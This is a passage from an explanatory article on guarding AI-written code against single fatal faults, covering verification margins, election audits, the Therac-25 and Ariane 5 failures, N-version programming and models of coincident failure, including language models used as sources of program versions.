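# Engineered redundancy against single fatal faults in AI-written code

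## Why one fault can be fatal, and what a verification margin is

Redundancy in engineering means giving a system more parts than it needs, so that one can fail without bringing down the rest. A hospital, for example, keeps a generator in case the mains fail. Software is harder to protect this way because programs fail from mistakes in their design or code, rather than from wear or breakage, and a spare copy contains the same mistakes. Engineers have two main ways to deal with this. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs for the same job, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides what the system does. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex program and switches control to a small verified fallback when the program misbehaves.

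Engineers developed both methods for code that people wrote, but AI now writes much of the code. AI agents drafted more than 40% of all pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to company figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). These percentages measure proposals, not lines of code, and are a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. Among accepted changes, the detected AI share was roughly 40 to 44% in TypeScript, Python and Rust, and 21 to 34% in Java, C# and C++, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

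GitHub hosts plenty of hobby projects, so company figures are a better guide to production code. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024. Nobody has measured the industry-wide share, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The closest estimate comes from a survey by the company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents put the share at 42% on average for 2025, counting both code that AI generated and code that it significantly assisted.

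The usual safeguard is for a person to read the code before accepting it into a project. How much reading is enough depends on how much error the finished program can tolerate.

### Faults, failures and demands

Here is a short function that is meant to return the number of days in a year:

```
def days_in_year(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 366
    return 365
```

The function is wrong because the Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years unless they are divisible by 400, so 1900 had 365 days and 2100 will too. The missing century rule is a *fault*, a defect in the text or design of a program. Each year that a user asks about is a *demand*, an input or situation on which the system must act correctly. Returning 366 for 2100 is a *failure*, a wrong result or unsafe action that a fault causes on a particular input. The fault is always present but causes a failure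 only on some demands. For example, the function gives the right answer for 2000.

The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand. The calendar repeats every 400 years and the function fails on three years in each cycle, so if users ask about all years equally often, the pfd is 3/400, or 0.75%. If they ask only about the years 1901 to 2099, the pfd is zero, and no test on those years will reveal the fault. The pfd therefore depends on how a program is used as well as on its code, so it can change when the program is put to a new use, even if the code stays the same.

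To count failures, a tester needs an *oracle*, which is any trusted way to tell whether an output is right. For the calendar function, a printed almanac would do. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used a reference program they called the gold program, which had already run through several million test cases. On every test, they compared 241 output values with the gold program's and recorded a failure if any differed. They conceded that the gold program might share a fault with every program they tested, but they thought this very unlikely.

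### How much error an election can absorb

Some results can contain many errors and still give the right outcome. The *verification margin* is the amount of error a result can absorb before its outcome becomes wrong. Suppose machines count a million paper ballots and report 550,000 votes for one candidate and 450,000 for the other, a lead of 100,000. Each vote for the loser that a machine misreads as a vote for the winner inflates the lead by two votes. To put the wrong candidate ahead, the machines must have misread more than 50,000 ballots, or 5% of the total.

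A wide margin makes checking cheap. An auditor draws ballots at random and compares each one with the machine's record of it. Call the share of ballots that would have to be wrong m. If the outcome really is wrong, each draw has at most a 1 − m chance of turning up a correctly read ballot, and the chance that n draws all look clean is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which is slightly less than e^(−mn). Setting that equal to α, the risk of accepting a wrong winner that the auditor will tolerate, gives

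n ≈ ln(1/α) / m

With m and α both at 5%, n is about 60. UC Berkeley's Stat 159 course notes, *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, give the same expression for an audit that finds no errors, with m written as half the lead. The formula does not include the number of ballots cast, so 60 error-free ballots give the same assurance in a town election as in a national one.

Sixty is an idealised figure. Real auditors find stray discrepancies, and they want to stop as soon as the evidence allows. They use risk-limiting audits. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) defines these by their guarantee that, if the reported outcome is wrong, the chance of the audit missing this stays below a limit fixed in advance. Efficient versions are sequential hypothesis tests, as *RiLACS* (2021) explains. The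 auditor weighs the evidence while examining ballots and either stops or continues, if necessary to a full hand count.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives a rule simple enough for pencil and paper. At a 10% risk limit and a 10-point lead, an audit that finds no errors can stop after 48 ballots, compared with 46 under the formula above. Each vote for the loser that the machine missed adds 14 ballots, and each one it counted for the winner adds 70.

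The audit sample can also stay small only if auditors can check the machine's reading of each ballot they draw. If the machines keep no record of how they read individual ballots, auditors can only sample the paper ballots and see whether the reported winner leads in the sample. For the same 10-point lead at 5% risk, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) puts the average sample at about 600 ballots. The sample needed for polling grows with the inverse square of the lead, while the sample needed for ballot-by-ballot comparison grows only with the inverse. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" if officials cannot show that the paper itself is intact.

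### A program with no margin

Now take a program of 100,000 lines with one fatal line, which on some demand makes the whole system do something irreparable. That single line is enough to spoil the outcome, so the program can absorb no error and its verification margin is zero. Putting m = 1/100,000 into the formula gives about 300,000 draws, three times the number of lines, because the formula allows for drawing the same line more than once. A reviewer who never repeats a line would still have to read 95,000 lines for a 95% chance of including the fatal one, since reading n different lines gives an n in 100,000 chance.

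A random sample of 60 lines with no faults supports the claim, at 5% risk, that fewer than 5% of the lines are faulty. That may be useful to a manager comparing two suppliers. But the code could still contain nearly 5,000 faulty lines, any one of which could be fatal.

The arithmetic overstates a reviewer's chance of catching the fatal fault, because a reviewer can read the line without recognising the fault. But it understates the chance for competent reviewers, who focus on the code that controls something dangerous instead of reading at random. Most faults in most programs do little harm, but to skip the other lines safely, a reviewer has to know that a fault in them cannot do serious damage, and that depends on the design of the system around the code.

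### The same fault in two radiation machines

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-rays, saw that the patient needed electrons, moved the cursor up and corrected the entry. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets, and a subroutine was supposed to check for edits during that time. But the subroutine cleared its flag at the end of its first pass, so it missed any later edits. If the operator finished the correction within the eight seconds, the machine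 was set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. The first patient, due to receive 180 rads, received roughly 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months later. The second died within three weeks.

AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, new classes of students kept tripping the fuses and breakers on a Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. After Tyler the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the editing fault. It had injured nobody, because the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL chose not to duplicate all of the older machine's hardware safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of their work. (Strictly, then, nobody took the interlocks out. AECL designed a new machine and left some of them off.)

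The same fault, triggered by the same kind of hurried typing, blew a fuse in one machine and killed people in the other. Accident records seldom offer a comparison this close to a controlled one. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which the software runs, not of the software itself.

The last of the six overdoses, at Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault, which did come down to about one line of code. A variable called Class3 recorded whether the program still had to check the position of the upper collimator, part of the equipment that shapes the beam. Zero meant no check was needed. The set-up routine added one to the variable on each pass to keep it above zero, and made several hundred passes for each treatment. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold at most 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program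 skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes. The patient, whose prescription was 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April of complications related to the overdose. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

Leveson and Turner warn against pinning any accident on a single cause, and much else was wrong here. AECL told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Still, the missing hardware could have stopped a fault that everyone had overlooked.

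The eventual redesign included a circuit that cuts the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software is doing, and an interlock on the turntable that carries the beam-shaping equipment. A consultant then read the code for two critical functions, beam scanning and energy selection, and found no faulty path through it. But the code was so tangled and the time so short that this inspection could not give much confidence, and AECL fitted hardware interlocks for those two functions as well.

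Hardware of this kind is less common than it was. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson looked back after thirty years and observed that software often controls the hardware backups manufacturers still use.

### Two copies of one program

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and motion. One unit was active and the other was on standby as a backup, but they had identical hardware and ran identical software.

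About 37 seconds in, that software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the integer's maximum of 32,767. The programmers had identified seven variables that might overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values would stay within bounds and because they had a limit on the processor's workload. The active unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

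The routine that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off. Nearly the same software had flown on the earlier Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly. As with the calendar function in the year 2100, an unchanged program faced new demands.

Using two identical units made sense as protection against broken hardware. If each unit fails at random on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. That multiplication does not apply to a design fault, because two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will fail together. The chance of losing both is then the same as the chance of losing one.

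The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and switching to the spare makes sense if an error always means that the unit has broken. On Flight 501, two healthy units shut down because of this policy. The Board also noted that the overflow alone did not doom the rocket, since the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude. It recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

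A standby unit with separately written software might have kept Ariane 5 on course, but it might also have failed in the same way. This is because the project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification, and a second team would have worked from the same specification.

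## How several versions and a voter work

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in papers from 1977 and 1978 to avoid the problem of identical copies. N is the number of separately written programs. Each program is a *version*, and the *voter* is the component that compares their outputs and either picks one or stops the system.

### From a specification to a vote

Every team starts from the same specification, which defines what the program must do, what each version must pass to the voter, and in what form. Some designs vote on intermediate results as well as on the final output. The specification must also identify the points where this happens, which Bishop calls cross-check points in *Review of Software Design Diversity*.

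The teams then write their versions without consulting one another. They send questions about the specification to a coordinator, who passes any correction on to every team. A poor specification can create a lot of work for the coordinator. In one NASA experiment, according to Bishop, each team asked an average of 150 questions, compared with 11 in a later experiment elsewhere.

In operation, every version receives the same input and the voter collects the outputs. If three versions of the calendar function receive the year 2100 and one lacks the century rule, that version returns 366, the other two return 365, and the voter passes on 365. The voter needs no oracle to supply the right answer, because it relies on agreement between versions. But if two of the teams had forgotten the century rule, the voter would have passed on 366.

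### Majorities, comparing pairs and one-out-of-two

With three versions and a majority vote, the system keeps running when one version fails. This suits a system that has no safe way to stop, such as a controller that holds an unstable aircraft steady.

When two versions disagree, neither has a majority. If one returns 365 and the other 366, a comparison shows that something failed but not which version is wrong. The pair therefore stops or gives up control, which is safe only if the system has a safe state to stop in or a backup to take over.

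Knight and Leveson describe two systems of this kind that were in use by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The system compared their outputs continuously and, if the difference exceeded a set threshold, disconnected itself after a set delay. The crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs to control points, signals and traffic around Gothenburg. When the two programs gave different results, the signals turned red.

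A reactor shutdown system, by contrast, must act only on the rare occasion when something goes wrong. Designers can let each version shut the reactor down by itself, an arrangement called one-out-of-two. This protects against one version missing a real emergency, but a false alarm from either version causes a needless shutdown. Bishop describes the pairs common in shutdown systems slightly differently, as pairs that take the safe action when their versions disagree. For a yes-or-no decision the logic is the same, because the versions disagree if only one calls for a shutdown. But a one-out-of-two system can do without a comparator, which could itself fail, if each version has its own switch.

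### The ideal gain

Suppose that each of three versions has a pfd of p. Suppose also that the versions have *failure independence*, meaning that one version's failure on a demand does not change the chance that another fails on it. The chance that two particular versions fail and the third succeeds is p²(1 − p), and there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three fail is p³. A majority of three therefore fails with probability

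3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.001, this comes to about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than for a single version. With five versions, at least three have to fail, and the figure falls to about 1 in 100 million.

The formula treats every *coincident failure*, in which two or more versions fail on the same demand, as a failure of the whole system. This is a little pessimistic if versions can be wrong in many different ways, because two different wrong answers leave the voter without a majority, so it can stop the system. If the output is yes or no, though, any two wrong answers match.

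Knight and Leveson describe the expected gain more simply, saying that the system's failure probability is, to a first approximation, proportional to the Nth power of a single version's. That holds for a system that fails only when all N versions fail. A three-version system with majority voting fails when two versions fail, so its failure probability is roughly proportional to the square of a single version's, not the cube.

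A comparing pair gives a wrong output with probability at most p², or 1 in a million when p is 0.001. But it interrupts service whenever exactly one version fails, which happens on about 2 demands in a thousand, twice as often as a single version would fail.

Bishop uses the same polynomial to estimate the probability that at least two of three versions contain no faults. If each version has a 90% chance of being faultless, the probability is 97%. If each has a 50% chance, the probability is also 50%, so the extra versions add nothing. A pair that stops on disagreement needs only one faultless version, and the probability of having one is 99% in the first case and 75% in the second. Bishop doubts that such odds would be acceptable for safety-related software. He thinks it would be more convincing to show that voting improves reliability even when most of the versions are faulty.

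In principle, three versions and a perfect voter can absorb any number of fatal faults, even if every version contains some, provided that no two versions fail on the same demand. The 100,000-line program with one fatal line, by contrast, had no verification margin. The formula assumes that the versions' failures overlap only by chance, but programmers who find the same part of a job difficult may well write versions that fail on the same demands.

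### Why voting is hard

The calendar function returns a whole number, so its outputs are easy to compare. Control software mostly calculates with fractions, which computers store to a limited number of digits, and the order of the arithmetic can affect the last digit. On most machines 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the program adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A voter that required exact equality would report a failure even though both versions were correct. An earlier trial at the Research Triangle Institute had this problem, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing such numbers.

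A voter can instead accept outputs that lie within some tolerance of each other, or choose the middle one of three. A tolerance that is too tight rejects good results, and one that is too loose lets two wrong results pass as agreement if they happen to be close. Some problems also have several right answers that are far apart. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of Pullum's textbook on software fault tolerance, gives the example of an equation with several roots. Different algorithms often find different roots, so three correct versions might return three different numbers.

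Rounding does more damage inside a program, where a tiny difference can decide which branch the program takes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) named this difficulty in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*. Suppose a controller must do one thing if a calculated temperature is above 100 degrees and another if it is not. Three versions calculate 99.9998, 99.9999 and 100.0001. The third takes a different branch from the others, and its final output may be very different from theirs. The other two can still outvote it, but if they split at a second threshold, the voter has three different outputs, all acceptable, and no majority.

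Rounding the values before the comparison only moves the boundary. Rounded to the nearest ten, 94.9 becomes 90 and 95.1 becomes 100. Brilliant and her co-authors proved that no other rule does better if each version applies it without communicating with the rest. As the textbook chapter states their theorem, only an algorithm that turns every number into the same constant can guarantee the same shorter representation for any two n-bit whole numbers that differ by less than 2ᵏ. If 1 and 2 must give the same result, and so must 2 and 3, and so on up the scale, then all numbers give the same result and the comparison is useless.

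A system of faultless versions can therefore fail to reach a decision, which would not happen to any one of them running alone. Brilliant and colleagues suggested that each version should flag its result whenever a comparison was too close to trust. The voter ignores the flagged results and uses the rest, so the system temporarily has less redundancy, or none.

How long such a disagreement lasts depends on what the versions store. Versions that use only the current inputs, or that keep revising what they have stored, will agree again as soon as the inputs move away from the threshold. For example, two versions of an autopilot that selects its flight mode by height may briefly be in different modes, but further height readings soon bring them back into agreement. If a decision is permanent, however, the versions may never agree again, even though neither has made a mistake. One version may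 mark a sensor as failed and ignore it from then on, while another, whose calculation came out just inside the limit, keeps using it. According to the textbook chapter, the only practical course for such systems is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe system.

Timing causes trouble too, because versions run at different speeds. The voter needs a deadline, and a correct but slow version can miss it. Versions that read their sensors at slightly different moments also work on different inputs. The A310's two processors were not synchronised, and the threshold and delay kept small or brief differences from disconnecting the system. A longer delay would have prevented more needless disconnections but slowed the system's reaction to a real failure. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, mentions a proposal to use time differences deliberately by feeding two versions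 data from successive moments, in the hope that they would not fail together. The system then had to correct for the time difference before comparing the outputs.

Designers also have to decide what to do with a version that has lost a vote. If it stays in service, its stored data may still be wrong, and it may keep losing votes. If the system shuts it off, the remaining two versions can detect the next failure but cannot outvote it. To bring the version back, the system has to give it correct data, but separately written programs store their data in different ways. The specification can prescribe a common format for this purpose, though this gives the teams less freedom to design their versions differently. Each of these measures also complicates the voter and the code around it, which can contain faults of their own.

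### What AI changes in the cost

N-version programming used to be a method for large organisations. *N-Version Programming*, a paper that describes it as a reusable design pattern, says that an individual or a small team could not decide to adopt it, because it needs several design teams. An earlier book of fault-tolerance patterns left it out for that reason.

Knight and Leveson report that some supporters in the 1980s hoped to recover the cost of writing several versions through savings elsewhere. These supporters argued that testing would be cheaper, because testers could run two versions on a large number of cases and take agreement as proof that both were right. Each version could also be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because the vote would compensate. One suggestion was even that hobbyist programmers could supply the versions by mail order.

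A developer can now get something similar from a large language model, without the wait. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that people are trying the method again because language models have cut the cost. The post mentions a recent project in which language models produced 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages.

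AI mainly saves work in writing the versions. Running N versions still takes roughly N times the computing power, somebody has to build the voter, and any change to the specification means changing every version.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) is an early tool for automating the method. It starts from an existing function, the reference, and prompts a language model for several substitutes that differ in their code but do the same thing. Each substitute must compile by itself, compile inside the reference's project, and pass the project's tests. A formal equivalence checker must then prove that the substitute behaves as the reference does. If the checker cannot finish the proof within a fixed limit of time and memory, Galápagos discards the substitute.

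Ron and colleagues tried this on 30 C functions from six open-source cryptography and multimedia projects. They obtained 234 substitutes that passed every check. Compilers often reduce different source code to the same machine code, but 126 of the substitutes were still distinct after compilation. Galápagos combines the surviving substitutes into one function that runs them all and terminates the program if their outputs differ. The combined function behaves like a comparing pair and is useful only where stopping is safe.

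The tool was designed to protect against faults in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler can turn correct source code into a wrong program without warning. Ron and colleagues show a short C program that should print −3 but printed −1 when compiled with Clang. Clang had 340 unresolved reports of such faults in July 2024. A compiler fault often depends on the exact form of the source code, so it is less likely to affect every substitute. In tests on reported Clang faults, the method protected the code.

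Checking substitutes for equivalence to a reference gives no protection against a fault in the reference itself. If someone gave Galápagos the calendar function without the century rule, the equivalence checker would accept only substitutes that repeated its error of returning 366 days for 2100. To guard against design mistakes, people or models have to write the versions from the specification without seeing one another's code. Nobody can then predict which inputs will make the versions differ or be wrong together.

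## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Two programmers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Suppose an employer asks a hundred programmers to write the calendar function separately, and thirty of them forget the century rule. Those thirty programs all return 366 for 2100, while all hundred give the correct answer for 2023. The employer picks two programs at random and runs both on a random year. The chance that the second program fails is about 0.2%. But if the first program has failed, the year must be a century year, and the chance that the second also fails is about 30%.

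Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave this effect a general mathematical form.

### Drawing two programs from one source

Eckhardt and Lee's model has two random events. The first is the writing of a version, which they treat as a random draw from a source. The source is all the programs that a certain kind of programmer might write to the specification, some more likely than others. The second is the arrival of a demand x, and some demands are also more likely than others.

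The *difficulty function*, θ(x), links the two. It is the probability that a version drawn from the source fails on demand x. In the calendar example θ is 0.3 for the year 2100 and zero for 2023. (Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors. The plainer name comes from later work, such as the review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*.)

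E[ ] denotes an average over demands, weighted by how often each occurs. The average pfd of a single version is p = E[θ].

Now take two versions and hold the demand fixed at x. Because the draws are separate, each version fails with probability θ(x) whatever the other does, and both fail with probability θ(x)². On any one demand, then, the versions do fail independently. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the figure that matters is the average of θ² over all demands. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

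P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, p², is what independent failures would give. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same on every demand that occurs. Separate development therefore leads to independent failure only if every demand is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. θ varies even if all versions handle most inputs correctly and only a few versions fail on the rest.

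Two coins can illustrate the variance term. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails 25% of the time. The true figure is the average of 16% and 36%, which is 26%.

Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second version fails once the first has failed:

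P(second fails, given that the first failed) = p + Var(θ)/p

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the extra term with two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump does not start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Likewise, one version's failure on a demand is evidence that the demand is hard. For flight software, Littlewood gives landing in severe wind shear as an example of a hard demand, compared with level flight in calm air.

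A demand can also be hard because it exposes errors that other demands hide. Bishop describes this effect, called error masking, which makes versions fail together even when their faults have nothing in common. Suppose a program's output is true if any one of several conditions is true. A version that wrongly calculates one condition as true gives a wrong output only when all the conditions are false. If they are all false on a tenth of demands, and two versions wrongly calculate different conditions as true, each on a random 1% of demands, then each version has a pfd of 0.001. Both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the rate expected if they failed independently. Bishop traced some otherwise puzzling coincident failures in reactor protection programs to this effect. Few programs are completely free of it, since any calculation that turns many inputs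 into fewer outputs can hide an error.

### Three sources with the same average

The harm from the variance depends on how the failures are spread over the demands. The three sources below all produce versions with an average pfd of 0.001, so a tester who measured only that average could not tell them apart. The figure for a majority of three comes from applying the previous section's formula, 3θ² − 2θ³, to each demand separately and averaging the results.

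| Source | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of a very large number fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 on every demand | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| θ = 0.5 on 0.2% of demands, 0 on the rest | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| θ = 0.8 on 0.125% of demands, 0 on the rest | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.00112 | 0.00125 |

If θ is 0.001 for every input, its variance is zero, and two versions fail together once in a million demands, as the independence formula predicts.

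With θ equal to 0.5 on 0.2% of demands, two versions both fail on 0.002 × 0.25 of demands, or 5 in 10,000. That is 500 times the rate if they failed independently. Majority voting among three versions is, on average, no more reliable than using one, because its chance of failing on a hard demand is 3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as for a single version.

When θ is 0.8 on 0.125% of demands, voting makes failure more likely. Most possible versions are wrong on these hard demands, so the majority is usually wrong too. Voting raises the chance of failure on them from 80% to 89.6%, and the overall pfd from 0.001 to about 0.0011.

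These cases are deliberately extreme. Eckhardt and Lee also worked through one they considered more realistic, though they had no data on real values of θ. In it, about 99% of demands cause no version to fail, the hardest cause one version in ten to fail, and the average pfd is about 2 in 10,000. Using five versions reduces the pfd by a factor of about 100. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the independence formula gives a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the pfd below one in a billion takes 17 versions instead of the 5 calculated by assuming independence.

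### The one-half rule

On a single demand, the failure probability of a majority of three minus that of a single version is

3θ² − 2θ³ − θ = θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1)

The sign depends only on whether θ is above or below one half. Adding more versions strengthens the effect in both directions. As the number grows, the chance that the majority fails goes to zero on demands where θ is below one half, and to one where it is above. Hence a simple rule: voting helps only on demands where fewer than half of all possible versions fail the same way. ("The same way" matters because wrong outputs that differ from each other cannot form a majority.)

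This rule limits what voting can achieve. However many versions a project uses, the vote will still fail on every demand that most of the source's programs get wrong. Adding versions can even make the vote less reliable overall. If the probability that a program from the source fails is below one half on some demands and above one half on others, extra versions improve the vote on the first group and worsen it on the second. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the pfd is lowest with seven versions and rises slowly as more are added, though it stays below that of a single version.

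A low average pfd does not guarantee that majority voting will help. With independent hardware parts, voting helps whenever the average failure probability is below one half. But voting makes failure more likely for the source with θ = 0.8, even though its average pfd is one in a thousand. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting helps on average, or at least does no harm, if θ never exceeds one half. They also proved that θ can exceed one half on some demands, provided that demands with θ equally far below one half are at least as common. For example, demands with θ = 0.8 must be no more common than demands with θ = 0.2.

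The rule does not apply to one-out-of-two systems, because they miss an emergency only when both versions miss it, and θ² is never larger than θ. With the source at θ = 0.8, adding a second version reduces the chance of a missed emergency from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000.

### Drawing from two different sources

Everything so far assumes that both versions come from one source. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a project forces its teams to work differently, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Each way of working, A or B, is then a source with its own difficulty function. On a fixed demand both versions fail with probability θA(x)·θB(x), and averaging over demands gives

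P(both fail) = E[θA·θB] = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

The source with θ = 0.5 on 0.2% of demands could be paired with another source that has the same figures but none of the same hard demands. Each would still have an average pfd of 0.001. On every demand, at least one of the two difficulties is zero, so their product is zero and the two versions never fail together. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in a million demands.

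Such a result requires the two sources to have almost no hard demands in common. If half of A's hard demands are also hard for B, both programs fail on 2.5 demands in 10,000. That is half the rate for two versions from the same source, but 250 times the rate expected if they failed independently. To match independence, the sources could share only 0.2% of their hard demands. Forcing the teams to work differently can therefore be well worth the effort and still leave the joint failure rate far above p².

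*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) puts all these possibilities on one scale by dividing the true probability of joint failure by pA·pB. For two versions with a pfd of 0.001 each, the ratio can be anywhere from 0, if they never fail together, to 1,000, if they always do. For the three sources in the table, the ratios are 1, 500 and 800. A ratio of 1 means the versions fail independently, and Littlewood and Povyakalo argue that an assessor cannot reasonably claim to know that a pair has exactly that ratio. An assessor can more sensibly state a probability that the ratio is no higher than 1.

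Negative covariance has at least one known mechanism. In the reactor protection programs, Bishop found pairs of faults in a yes-or-no output where one version, when wrong, always gave 1 and the other, when wrong, always gave 0. Only one of those answers can be wrong on a given input, so these faults could never make both versions fail together. The researchers discovered this only because they could switch individual faults on and off. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify a claim of negative correlation in advance for a real system.

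For one-out-of-two systems, mixing sources is fairly safe. The product θA·θB is never larger than the average of θA² and θB², so a mixed pair is at least as good as choosing at random between two A versions and two B versions. It can still be worse than the better of those two pairs. Suppose A's programs fail 10% of the time on 1% of demands and never on the rest. Two of them then fail together once in 10,000 demands. If B's programs fail 20% of the time on those same demands and B is the worse method overall, a mixed pair fails together twice as often as two A programs, even if B's hardest demands are different ones.

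Littlewood and colleagues warn that under majority voting, programs written by three different methods can do worse than three written by one. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix in a two-out-of-three system. For example, suppose there are three kinds of hard demand, each making up 0.05% of the total. Programs from method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those from B on kinds 1 and 3, and those from C on kinds 2 and 3. Every program has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.1%. A system with one program from each method gets two wrong votes on each kind of hard demand, so its pfd is 0.15%. A system with three programs from A has a pfd of 0.1%.

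### AI models as sources

Eckhardt and Lee's population of possible programs was largely a thought experiment, because no project hires hundreds of teams to write the same program. A developer can sample such a population from a language model by sending it the same prompt many times, in separate sessions with the same settings. The resulting programs are independent draws from one source, so the variance term applies to them in full, even though their text differs.

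This also makes θ measurable. Littlewood and colleagues considered θ practically impossible to estimate for a new project, since somebody would first have to write a large number of versions. A model can write several hundred, and the share that fail on a given demand is an estimate of θ for that demand. The developer still needs an oracle to count the failures.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, apply the same reasoning to models that answer questions. In their analysis, the correlation between two samples from one model is

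ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

where θ is now the chance of a wrong answer to a given question. For the three sources in the table, ρ is 0, about 0.5 and about 0.8. They also show that, as the number of samples grows, the winner of the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer is wrong, more sampling only makes the error more certain. Nor does it necessarily help to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. With one small model this lowered ρ but left the vote no more accurate, because the additional variety consisted of wrong answers.

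On some questions, a model hardly ever produces the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) looked at votes among 16 responses from the same model. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases. In the rest, no method of choosing among the responses could have found it.

Different models are different sources, so Littlewood and Miller's formula applies, and somebody has to measure the covariance. Using models from different companies is no evidence that the covariance is low, since developers train their models on much of the same public code. In an experiment reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), programs from a range of agents and models failed together on 429 test cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Human and AI authors may differ more in which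 inputs their programs fail on. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one of three small tasks, some human–AI pairs failed together less often than independent programs would.

### What the formulas leave out

Eckhardt and Lee's formula, like the one for independent versions, counts differing wrong outputs as a failure of the whole system. They deliberately chose this for systems with no safe state and no backup to take over. This is too harsh for a system that can stop safely. Suppose 40% of versions get a demand right and the other 60% are split evenly among six different wrong outputs. With three versions, the formula gives a failure probability of 65%, but the chance that two or more agree on the same wrong output is 17%. The remaining 48% is the chance that there is no majority, in which case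 the system stops.

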